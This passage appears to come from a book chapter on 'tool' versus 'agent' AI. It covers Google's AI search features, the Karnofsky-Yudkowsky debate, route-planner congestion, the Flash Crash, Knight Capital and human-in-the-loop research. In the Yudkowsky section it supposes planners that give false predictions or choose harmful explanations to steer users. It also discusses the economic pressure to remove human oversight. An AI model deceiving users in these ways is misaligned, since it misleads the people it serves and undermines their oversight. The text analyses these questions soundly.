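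Asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Someone who opened all three would still not have known which year was right. In another case, a user could have found the error by opening one link. The overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the hall's list of members, which includes him.

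Writing pages to rank well in search has also become more rewarding. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a fictitious hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him in its overview as a leading hot-dog-eating tech journalist and cited his victory. The claim appeared there as Google's own statement, whereas in a list of links it would have been a boast on Germain's website. Google replied that its spam protections block the overwhelming majority of such material and that most examples involve searches nobody would really make.

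### Conversation

According to PPC Land (2025), Google announced AI Mode on March 5, 2025, as an experiment for paying subscribers who opted in. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the company had rolled it out across the United States by mid-July. AI Mode gives a written response with links, and users can ask follow-up questions.

Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* explains the process with a question about how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat. The model makes a plan, runs several searches at once on different parts of the question (a technique Google calls "query fan-out"), adjusts the plan based on what it finds, and combines the results into one response. If confidence in the response is low, the user gets ordinary web results instead.

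With the classic engine, a person comparing the three devices would have typed several queries and revised them after seeing the results. In AI Mode the model writes the queries, which is another choice the software has taken over. The user still decides what to ask and when the answer is good enough. The functions and interface also differ from the classic engine's, because the user interacts through conversation, which has no fixed list of functions, as with any chat assistant.

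Google's AI Mode lets users ask follow-up questions, whereas the classic engine treated each query separately. Someone who asks AI Mode to compare cats and dogs can then type "Which one lives longer?" and get an answer about cats and dogs. But Google warns that the system sometimes mistakenly carries context into a question the user meant separately.

The AI Mode group in Agarwal and Sen's experiment made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual, even though a whole conversation counted as one search. Their ratings of Google fell from about 4 out of 5 to about 3. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions that forced Google to show plain web links. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because of the dropouts. The test was also unnatural because it sent people to AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted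 to reach their bank's website. Many people do use AI Mode when they can choose. Google claimed it had over a billion monthly users by May 2026.

### Calls, agents and bookings

On November 13, Srinivasan (2025) announced in *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* that Google would telephone shops for its users. Someone in the United States who searches for a toy "near me" may see a "Let Google Call" button. After they tap it and answer a few questions about what they want, the software helps identify which shops to call, asks about stock and prices, and sends a summary by email or text.

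The user starts the call but can't direct it, and learns only what the summary contains. The call also takes up the time of a shop assistant who didn't ask for it but has to answer. The consequences are small, however, because the software only collects information.

Google set stricter limits on spending. A feature it launched the same day tracks a product's price and tells the user when it falls within their budget. Google can then buy the product on some sellers' websites, but only after the user confirms the purchase and delivery details.

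Google's *A new era for AI Search*, which PPC Land attributes to Reid, introduced "information agents" at the company's I/O conference on May 19, 2026. These agents run in the background around the clock. A person looking for an apartment, for example, describes everything they need, and the agent scans websites, social posts and Google's own data and notifies them when a suitable listing appears. Google had promised the agents to subscribers of two paid plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reported that they became available on June 12 to Ultra subscribers only, with wider access to follow. 9to5Google (2026) saw speed as their main advantage over the scheduled tasks in Google's Gemini app, since those tasks run at set intervals.

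An information agent can keep searching for weeks after a single instruction, without a command for each search. Google has sent email alerts since 2003, but an alert only looks for a phrase the user has set. An information agent looking for an apartment has to interpret criteria such as "quiet street" or "good light". If it wrongly rejects an apartment, the user never finds out that the apartment existed, whereas a bad result in a list of links is visible.

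The same announcement undermined the idea of a predefined interface more literally. Google planned to let Search write code for an interactive diagram while answering a question, or build a fitness tracker that the user could return to every week. The company's designers would supply the components but would not choose the particular controls on the user's screen.

Byers (2026) announced hotel booking in AI Mode on August 27, 2026, in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*. The process is fairly conventional. The user describes a trip and gets a list of hotels with reviews, then picks one, selects "Continue on Google", chooses a room, checks the cancellation policy and pays with Google Pay. The hotel or booking site remains the seller and handles any complaints. The feature launched only in the United States, in English, with ten partners.

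PhocusWire, a travel industry publication, calls this "agentic hotel booking". But after the initial selection of hotels, the user makes every choice by pressing predefined buttons, and nothing happens until they press one. It is much closer to the tool paradigm than an information agent is, and arguably closer than an AI Overview, which books nothing but determines which sources most people will rely on.

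### Two products behind one box

In Agarwal and Sen's data from early 2026, 58% of searches produced no overview, and Google promised in its May announcement that people would continue to get a range of results. Reid's claim at I/O that "Google search is AI search through and through", reported by PPC Land, therefore exaggerates what users get. Someone who looks up a recipe, reads the list and opens a page is still using a tool, even if they also have an information agent looking for apartments in the meantime.

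Until May 2026, the two were fairly easy to tell apart because AI Mode had its own tab. The redesigned search box, which Google began rolling out on the day of the announcement, accepts long descriptions, images, files, videos and browser tabs, and suggests ways to word a question. People can also move straight from an AI Overview into a conversation. TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* quotes Reid as saying that most users "don't have to think about where to go".

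A written answer is convenient, but it leaves more of the judgement to the search engine than a list of sources does. Google now makes more of the choice between the two by default. People who want only the links have to know how to ask for them, and NPR (2026) found various tips circulating online for avoiding the AI features.

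## Route planners and the argument over "tool mode"

A route planner, like a classic search engine, ranks the options and leaves the choice to the user. In 2011 Google Maps became the main example in an argument about whether very powerful AI could work the same way. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it could and probably would. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the comparison hid most of the difficulty. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

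### Karnofsky's case

People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute as a charity, so in May and June 2011 Karnofsky discussed its ideas by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters. Karnofsky published the exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011)). Tallinn co-wrote the chapter on the tool paradigm eleven years later.

The institute feared that a very capable AI would have a goal and reshape the world to achieve it. Karnofsky asked why it would have to act. If a computer could work out the consequences of each possible action, its designers could have it report them instead of acting. He pictured something like Google Maps, where the user enters a destination, gets a route and a map of it, and can then add constraints or change the destination. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone connects the two, a step Karnofsky called "neither easy nor tempting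 to any reasonable person".

On May 18 he wrote this idea out as pseudocode, a program sketched partly in English. It is easiest to follow on a small map with four points: Home, North, South and Office. Driving from Home to North takes 10 minutes, and North to Office takes another 20. Home to South takes 14 minutes, and South to Office takes another 14.

1. The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. For "get me to the office quickly", each minute costs one point.
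2. It takes the first possible action, driving through North, and predicts the result, which is arrival after 30 minutes.
3. It scores that result at −30 and keeps it as the best so far.
4. It does the same for the route through South. That takes 28 minutes and scores −28, so it replaces the northern route.
5. With no actions left to check, it reports the winner: the southern route, with its predicted time.

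A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished a tool from an agent by the last step. Both calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given data D. A tool then displays A, along with its likely consequences and other options that scored well, while an agent carries out A. On the small map, an agent would follow the same first four steps and then start the car.

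Karnofsky claimed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, acted as an agent when it gave answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its top candidates with their scores. He concluded that even AGI could run in "tool mode", and that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". He was less confident that intelligence always involves listing and scoring actions before taking any. He also accepted that some ways of building AGI, such as copying a human mind without understanding it, might rule out a tool mode.

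Google Maps, as Karnofsky described it, fits Tallinn and Ngo's later definition well, since it has a fixed function and does nothing until someone asks for a route. But tool mode is much broader than the tool paradigm, because Karnofsky's distinction concerns autonomy and doesn't limit flexibility. A system in tool mode could take any question and still count as a tool, provided it only displayed the answer.

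In the emails, he expected that a greedy or malicious owner could use such a system to take over the world. But he claimed that the program itself would have no reason to deceive its user, because it wouldn't want anything. People could also improve it by experiment, inspecting a plan, adjusting the program and trying again. The institute hoped instead to work out a theory of safe goals before anyone switched on a powerful system.

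Tallinn objected that a tool of this kind would be unstable because someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he didn't think people would do it until they were very confident it was safe.

Tallinn also worried about the prediction step, which he called "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. To predict the world better than any person can, a program might need more computing power or new experiments, and getting them could have side effects. Karnofsky saw prediction as a calculation on fixed data, and noted that people predict the results of actions all the time without performing them. If more data would help, the tool could recommend collecting it. By the end of June, Karnofsky thought he and Tallinn disagreed less about computer science than about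 philosophy and how people would use such a system.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Karnofsky's pseudocode checks every possible action. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that Google Maps can't do that because even one city has far too many routes. He would start with A*, a standard search method that first extends the partial route with the lowest sum of time taken so far and estimated time remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the fastest route. When A* is too slow, programmers can use weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by a number greater than 1. Weighted A* usually checks fewer routes but may not find the fastest one.

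The difference shows up even on the four-point map. Suppose the program estimates the remaining time from the straight-line distance. North is close to the office but the road winds, so the program estimates 8 minutes for a drive that takes 20. From South, it estimates 13 minutes and the drive takes 14.

| Point | Time so far (g) | Estimate (h) | A*: g + h | Weighted A*, w = 2: g + 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
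| North | 10 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| South | 14 | 13 | 27 | 40 |

Both methods try North first and find that the whole trip takes 30 minutes. Plain A* scores South at 27, which is below 30, so it checks that route and finds the 28-minute trip. Weighted A* scores South at 40, so it stops and displays the northern route, which is two minutes slower. Weighted A* guarantees only that the trip will take no more than w times as long as the fastest one, or 56 minutes here.

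The recommendation thus depends on the search method as well as on what the user asked for. This hardly matters for a route planner, because every candidate follows existing roads and the worst result is a slow drive. Yudkowsky was thinking of problems where nobody gets close to the best answer. It took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer, even though anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution. A general planner that could outdo people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, and its plans would depend partly on what was easy for it to invent.

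He next criticized the word "report". If someone asks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein will even fold as predicted. A driver can check a suggested route much more easily. They can see it on a map, notice if it uses a bridge they know to be closed, and find out by the end of the trip whether the predicted time was right.

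In the comments under his reply, Yudkowsky added that a program also has to choose which consequences to report. Suppose it has two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one destroys her music collection. A list of every effect would never end, and leaving out the trivial ones requires knowing what the user cares about. Route planners have a mild form of this problem. They show time and distance, but a driver may not learn that the shortcut is a steep lane past a primary school until they reach it.

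Karnofsky answered that ordinary software regularly overcomes this difficulty. He couldn't have made sense of Google Maps' raw calculations, but the route map let him understand its prediction. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought working out why it recommended a particular film would be much harder. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of finding out, but admitted that this was an intuition.

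Designers might respond by having the program prefer plans that the user can understand. Yudkowsky argued that this creates a new problem, because the program is now choosing explanations by some criterion, and the highest-scoring explanation may be harmful. He borrowed an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is near and unavoidable, and the patient despairs and takes their own life. This answer could score well because the prediction was accurate and the disease was eliminated at no cost.

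Other criteria cause other problems. If the program scores only how good the outcome is, it may give a false prediction that leads the user to do what it rates as good. If it scores the user's happiness, it may persuade them to take drugs.

In theory, Karnofsky's design avoids the disease example. His program scores the actions a person might take, not the sentences it displays, and he specified in the comments that a fixed procedure with no goal of its own should display the results. Google Maps works roughly this way, since it always shows a line on a map, a time and a list of turns. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could put a superhuman plan into words without reasoning about how people would understand them. His disease example is therefore a good objection to a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which a route planner doesn't do.

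Yudkowsky's last argument, which doesn't depend on superhuman AI, is that most software acts without asking, contrary to Karnofsky's claim that it normally makes suggestions to people. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, a factory robot moves its arm, and a trading program buys and sells within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought people overlook these cases because they mostly notice the small part of software that they deal with directly.

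This seems to be his strongest point about existing technology. It leaves Karnofsky's claim about separability mostly intact, because a car's stability control could display "brake the left rear wheel" and wait for the driver to act. But the car would leave the road before the driver had read the message. Programmers can usually build a tool version, but often nobody would want it, especially where competitors gain by leaving out the human step.

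Some readers thought Yudkowsky had attacked a narrow version of the idea. One commenter complained that Karnofsky had pointed to a vast range of possible tools and that Yudkowsky had dismissed them all because a small subset would be dangerous. Google Maps, for example, evidently works without doing computer science research. Another commenter mentioned automated theorem provers, which have produced results that people hadn't, and suggested that similar programs might handle a Rubik's Cube without humanlike research.

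The complaint is fair for useful, limited software, and Yudkowsky's arguments about research and unverifiable plans give no reason to worry about such software. But Karnofsky had used Google Maps as a model for something far more powerful. In his emails to Tallinn, he imagined a system that could cure every disease and design all-powerful weapons, so Yudkowsky reasonably asked how anyone would check its plans.

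### When thousands of drivers take the same advice

The discussion thread *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* asks whether the prediction step should estimate what will happen if people take a certain action, or what will happen if the computer recommends it. This question affects present-day route planners. The two estimates are the same for a single driver on empty roads, but *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) puts Google Maps' users at over 2 billion a month, and recommendations to that many people change the traffic. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, observes that influencing how people drive is the whole purpose of such software, since nobody asks for directions without meaning to drive.

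One possible result is Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered it in 1968. The same four points, with different travel times, are enough to produce it. Every morning, 4,000 drivers go from Home to Office.

- Home to North and South to Office are narrow roads. Each takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it.
- Home to South and North to Office are wide roads. Each takes 45 minutes, whatever the traffic.

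The drivers split evenly, 2,000 through North and 2,000 through South. Each journey then takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

Now the city opens a link from North to South that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives after about 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes, a saving of 25. Others notice and do the same. Once all 4,000 drivers are using both narrow roads, the journey takes 4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take even longer, at 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Everyone's journey now takes 15 minutes longer than it did before the link opened.

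A planner that recommended the link to all 4,000 drivers would give each of them the correct answer. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45, so the link is each driver's fastest option whatever the others do. Drivers could discover this without an app, but an app helps them find it sooner and also reaches people who don't know the area.

If the planner hid the link from everyone, the journey would go back to 65 minutes. But it would then withhold a 40-minute route from each user for the benefit of the group, and the user would have no way of knowing. Karnofsky's safeguard, in which a person looks at the proposed route and decides whether to take it, doesn't help here, because each driver can check their own route and find nothing wrong with it.

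Real road networks are more complicated, and the best available estimates of the effect come from simulations. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions on average. For users whose route the app changed, the savings were 12.5% and 3.4%. The researchers worked at Google. They used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were unusually quiet, and expected greater savings once congestion returned.

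*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that expectation. It combines GPS data and road maps with the routes that Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom recommend, and varies the share of drivers who follow them. In light traffic, the services reduced emissions. In heavy traffic, they did so only when few drivers used them. As more drivers used them, the reduction shrank, disappeared or gave way to a rise in emissions.

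These results are compatible, because Google's figures come from fairly light traffic. They also measure different things, since Arora and colleagues report savings for the app's users, who could gain while other drivers or residents of side streets lose. Neither simulation shows what happened on actual roads. People blame navigation apps for many documented cases of local congestion, and Gwern mentions Los Angeles, but a traffic jam on one street doesn't show whether the city as a whole was better or worse off.

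Drivers judge when to rely on the apps. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019), a study of drivers in the Philippines, describes one who preferred Google Maps for short commutes with few alternative routes, and another who switched to Waze when her car's built-in system gave wrong directions. The drivers treated Waze as an authority when they were anxious not to be late, and they used it mainly on familiar commutes where they had met congestion before, which are also the trips on which many people want the same shortcut.

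### What people built instead

Karnofsky changed his view of tools and agents fairly soon, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* attributes the change to progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, and he now thought this might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. His case had also assumed that people could generally see how a program reached its results, which the new methods made very hard. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that the approach would prove infeasible.

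Gwern also argues that agents will be better even at the calculation that Karnofsky wanted to separate from action. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem, whereas a tool is limited to the data it has. An agent can also match any tool by only reporting its answer. This argument shows that agents could perform better, but not that the extra performance is worth the risk. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain, because people would rather be driven to their destination than be given good advice about the route.

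In April 2023, a month after the release of GPT-4, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked members of the Effective Altruism Forum which side had been right. JP Addison thought that both sides had been "fairly wrong". In his view, AI systems had turned out far more general than supporters of tool AI had expected, but they were also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him. Another member, Habryka, disagreed with that description because language models predict what people write, and people pursue goals.

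Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, thought the default path led to exactly the agents MIRI had worried about. He said he would count himself as very wrong if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete" and there had been no coordinated effort to hold back agents.

West asked the same question on LessWrong, under the title *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*. One commenter credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. Another saw a problem for MIRI's side. MIRI had used the story of an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room because it keeps trying to make success more certain. The commenter argued that chat models mostly interpreted requests with common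 sense, but still took the risk of deception seriously.

Kokotajlo's five years run until 2028, but AI systems such as Google's information agents and Waymo's self-driving cars already do much more than autocomplete. His expectation has held up better than Addison's reading of the evidence, which was reasonable for the chat models of early 2023.

Yudkowsky was right that people would want software to act, and he noted in 2012 that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in improving Google Maps. But he mostly discussed a planner that searches for whatever scores highest on an explicit criterion, whereas language models get much of their ability from predicting human text. That may be why they handle ordinary requests better than his examples suggest, though it doesn't make a plan any easier for a user who lacks the expertise to check.

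Karnofsky's technical claim has held up rather well. Developers can still choose whether a language model's output goes to a screen for someone to read or to another program that carries it out. But that also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, as Tallinn warned. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that people wouldn't want to connect a system's output to something that acts on it. A Waymo passenger gives a destination, and the software picks the route and drives the car. Karnofsky's expectation that people would wait until they were confident of a system's safety holds up better in this case, since Waymo tested its cars for years before selling rides to the public.

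## Automated trading

Trading programs have as narrow a purpose as route planners, but they also carry out their own decisions. A program that sells shares can't do anything else, and its operator chooses a few settings before starting it. It may then send thousands of orders before anyone checks one. Its functions are fixed, so any doubt about calling it a tool comes from its autonomy.

### How an execution algorithm works

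Selling a large block of shares at once usually gets a poor price. Suppose a fund wants to sell 2,000 shares, and buyers have offered to take 500 at $50.00, 500 at $49.90 and 1,000 at $49.50. A single order would use up all three offers and average about $49.73 a share. If the fund sells in small pieces, new buyers have time to arrive.

An execution algorithm automatically splits an order into smaller ones. The operator specifies what to sell, how much and how fast, and can usually add a minimum price and a finishing time. The operator can set the pace as a percentage of the market's trading volume. With a target of 10%, if 20,000 shares were traded in the last minute, the program sells 2,000 in the next. If volume rises to 30,000, it sells 3,000. If the price falls below the operator's minimum, the program stops selling until the price recovers.

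The operator decides to sell and sets rules for all the smaller decisions. Using those rules and the same market data, someone could work out each order by hand. But the operator must choose the rules without knowing what the market will do.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. That September, staff from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint report on the causes. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

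At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already turbulent day, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, and the company was selling to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

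This rule made the program sell faster whenever the market was busier, even if the extra activity came from traders reselling the contracts it had just sold. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded, and 4,500 after a minute in which 50,000 were traded.

Many of the buyers didn't want to keep the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues studied firms that normally buy and resell within the day, including high-frequency traders, whose programs trade in very large volumes. Together these firms never held a net total of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company was trying to sell. The high-frequency traders kept to the same trading pattern as on the previous three days, even while prices were collapsing.

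By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggered when a chain of stop orders (orders that take effect automatically at a chosen price) would otherwise have moved the price by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. Trading reopened with an auction, and the price stabilised and then began to rise.

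The share market had no equivalent safeguard and kept falling, according to CME Group, which owns the exchange. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some companies' shares, but CME Group says orders for those shares went to other trading venues instead. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. In the 20 minutes after 2:40, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the SEC says some were at $100,000. By the end of the day, the main indices were down only about 3%.

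The fund company's program did what its operator had specified. Someone at the company had about 13 minutes to notice the falling price and cancel the sale of the remaining 40,000 contracts before the exchange stepped in, but in the last few seconds only an automatic safeguard could have reacted in time. A minimum price set before the program started could have paused the selling without anyone watching.

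Accounts differ on how much of the crash the program caused. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a growing shortage of buyers. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he never meant to execute. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund company's program never sent orders that would execute immediately, but Kirilenko and colleagues cite another analysis in which half of its orders were of that kind.

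### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its software. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the incident in detail. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. It developed over nine years:

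1. The router once had a function called Power Peg, which a particular flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) switched on. It counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight gave up using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier stage of the router's code. It didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
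3. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused Power Peg's old flag. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
4. On August 1, customers' orders with that flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Because nothing there counted the shares any more, the server kept sending orders that it should have stopped.

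Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but didn't pass this information to the router. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

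Unlike the fund company in 2010, which had asked for the selling that took place, nobody at Knight had asked for any of these trades. Knight's staff had several chances to intervene. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of them 97 e-mails before the market opened at 9:30, about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

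When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused orders arriving there to activate Power Peg too.

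Forty-five minutes was plenty of time for Knight's staff to disconnect the computer, but they had no procedure for deciding when to do so, and the people closest to the problem made it worse. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have needed only simple arithmetic, but the SEC pointed out that Knight had no control that did this.

### Gwern's economic argument

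Gwern thinks trading shows why users will replace tools with agents. A trading firm wants profit rather than excellent advice on which share to own for a few microseconds, and a competitor whose program doesn't wait for approval will trade first. Gwern also claims that agents learn better, but the rest of his case depends on the drawbacks of keeping a person involved.

He uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for how much a whole process speeds up when one part of it does:

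overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a trading decision takes two seconds, one for the program's calculation and one for a person's approval. If only the calculation gets faster, p is 0.5.

| Speed of the program | Calculation | Approval | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
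| Original | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 1.33 |
| 10 times faster | 0.1 s | 1 s | 1.1 s | 1.82 |
| 100 times faster | 0.01 s | 1 s | 1.01 s | 1.98 |
| Instant | 0 s | 1 s | 1 s | 2 |

Making the program faster can at most double the speed of the decision, because the person still takes a second. But the faster the program is, the greater the speedup from removing the person. With the original program, removing the person cuts the time from 2 seconds to 1. With a program 100 times faster, it cuts the time from 1.01 seconds to 0.01, which makes each decision 101 times faster. Gwern therefore expects the pressure to remove the person to increase as AI improves, until a firm might prefer an AI system that is worse than the person in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

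The arithmetic is right, and nobody approves such trades one by one because approving 4 million of them at one second each would take 46 days without a break. Gwern adds that Knight's losses are "not too surprising", since no profitable high-frequency firm could afford to put many people in the loop. This is less convincing. Amdahl's law applies to a check that delays each order, but a person can set a limit before the market opens and a computer can enforce it very quickly. Even if competition forced Knight to give up human approval, the firm could still have enforced its $2 million limit.

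Gwern's other main example, advanced chess, is about human mistakes as well as speed. In this form of the game, each player is a person working with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used a program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, people who weren't grandmasters were leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The person's role shrank to preparing openings before the game.

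Chess suits his argument unusually well because the rules never change, the result is unambiguous, and the program has all the information about the board that the person has. The person's remaining job also resembles that of someone running an execution algorithm, who does the useful work before the program starts.

### Does a human partner help?

Experiments have tested whether the same thing happens in other work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

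People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the breakdown most relevant to Gwern's argument. The pair outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss came from decision-making tasks, while pairs that created content did better than either partner alone. It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect. That left open the possibility that the problem was disappearing as AI improved.

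Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also had a score for the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

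The new analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the figures, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results varied widely between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone may not be typical.

In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that other features of those experiments might explain the difference. A person can improve on the AI's answers if they can tell when to overrule it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) kept the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The more reliably it distinguished them, the more often the pair outscored both the person alone and the AI alone.

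This research supports Gwern on routine decisions. When an AI system is better than a person, letting the person change each of its answers will probably make the average result worse. But average scores are a poor measure of how well human review protects against rare disasters. Someone approving the orders from Knight's router would only have added delay on an ordinary day, but could have saved the firm hundreds of millions of dollars on August 1, 2012. A short experiment is unlikely to include such a day.

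### Limits set in advance

Regulators don't expect a person to approve every order a trading program places, but they require safeguards and a way to shut the program down. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that makes brokers automatically block orders once a customer or the firm itself passes a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also block orders that look mistaken or duplicated, and each firm's chief executive must certify the controls every year.

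The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule (SEC, 2013). Responsibility stayed with the firm and its people, as it would with a faulty calculator.

Exchanges have limits too, such as the five-second pause that halted the fall in the E-mini. Fortune (2020) describes circuit breakers that stop trading across the US share market when prices have fallen by 7%, and again at 13% and 20%. These measures respond to price in the same way whether a person or a program is selling.

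Preset controls protect only against failures that someone has anticipated. Knight did limit orders to prices within 9.5% of the market price, but the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the disaster. It also couldn't stop millions of unwanted orders at normal prices. Earlier, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after leaving test data in a live system. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

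Limits in one market can also fail because orders can move to another, as they did for Accenture. The SEC (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved markets in many ways under normal conditions, but that some kinds may make a crisis worse. It also reported concern that a failure in one firm's system could spread widely.

A trading program only partly fits the strict definition of the tool paradigm. Its functions are fixed, and its interface normally shows them, though Knight's program included Power Peg, a function nobody at the firm meant to keep. But the operator doesn't choose each action, since most orders go out before the operator sees them. The program still seems to be a tool in the everyday sense, as an automatic lathe is even though nobody guides each cut.

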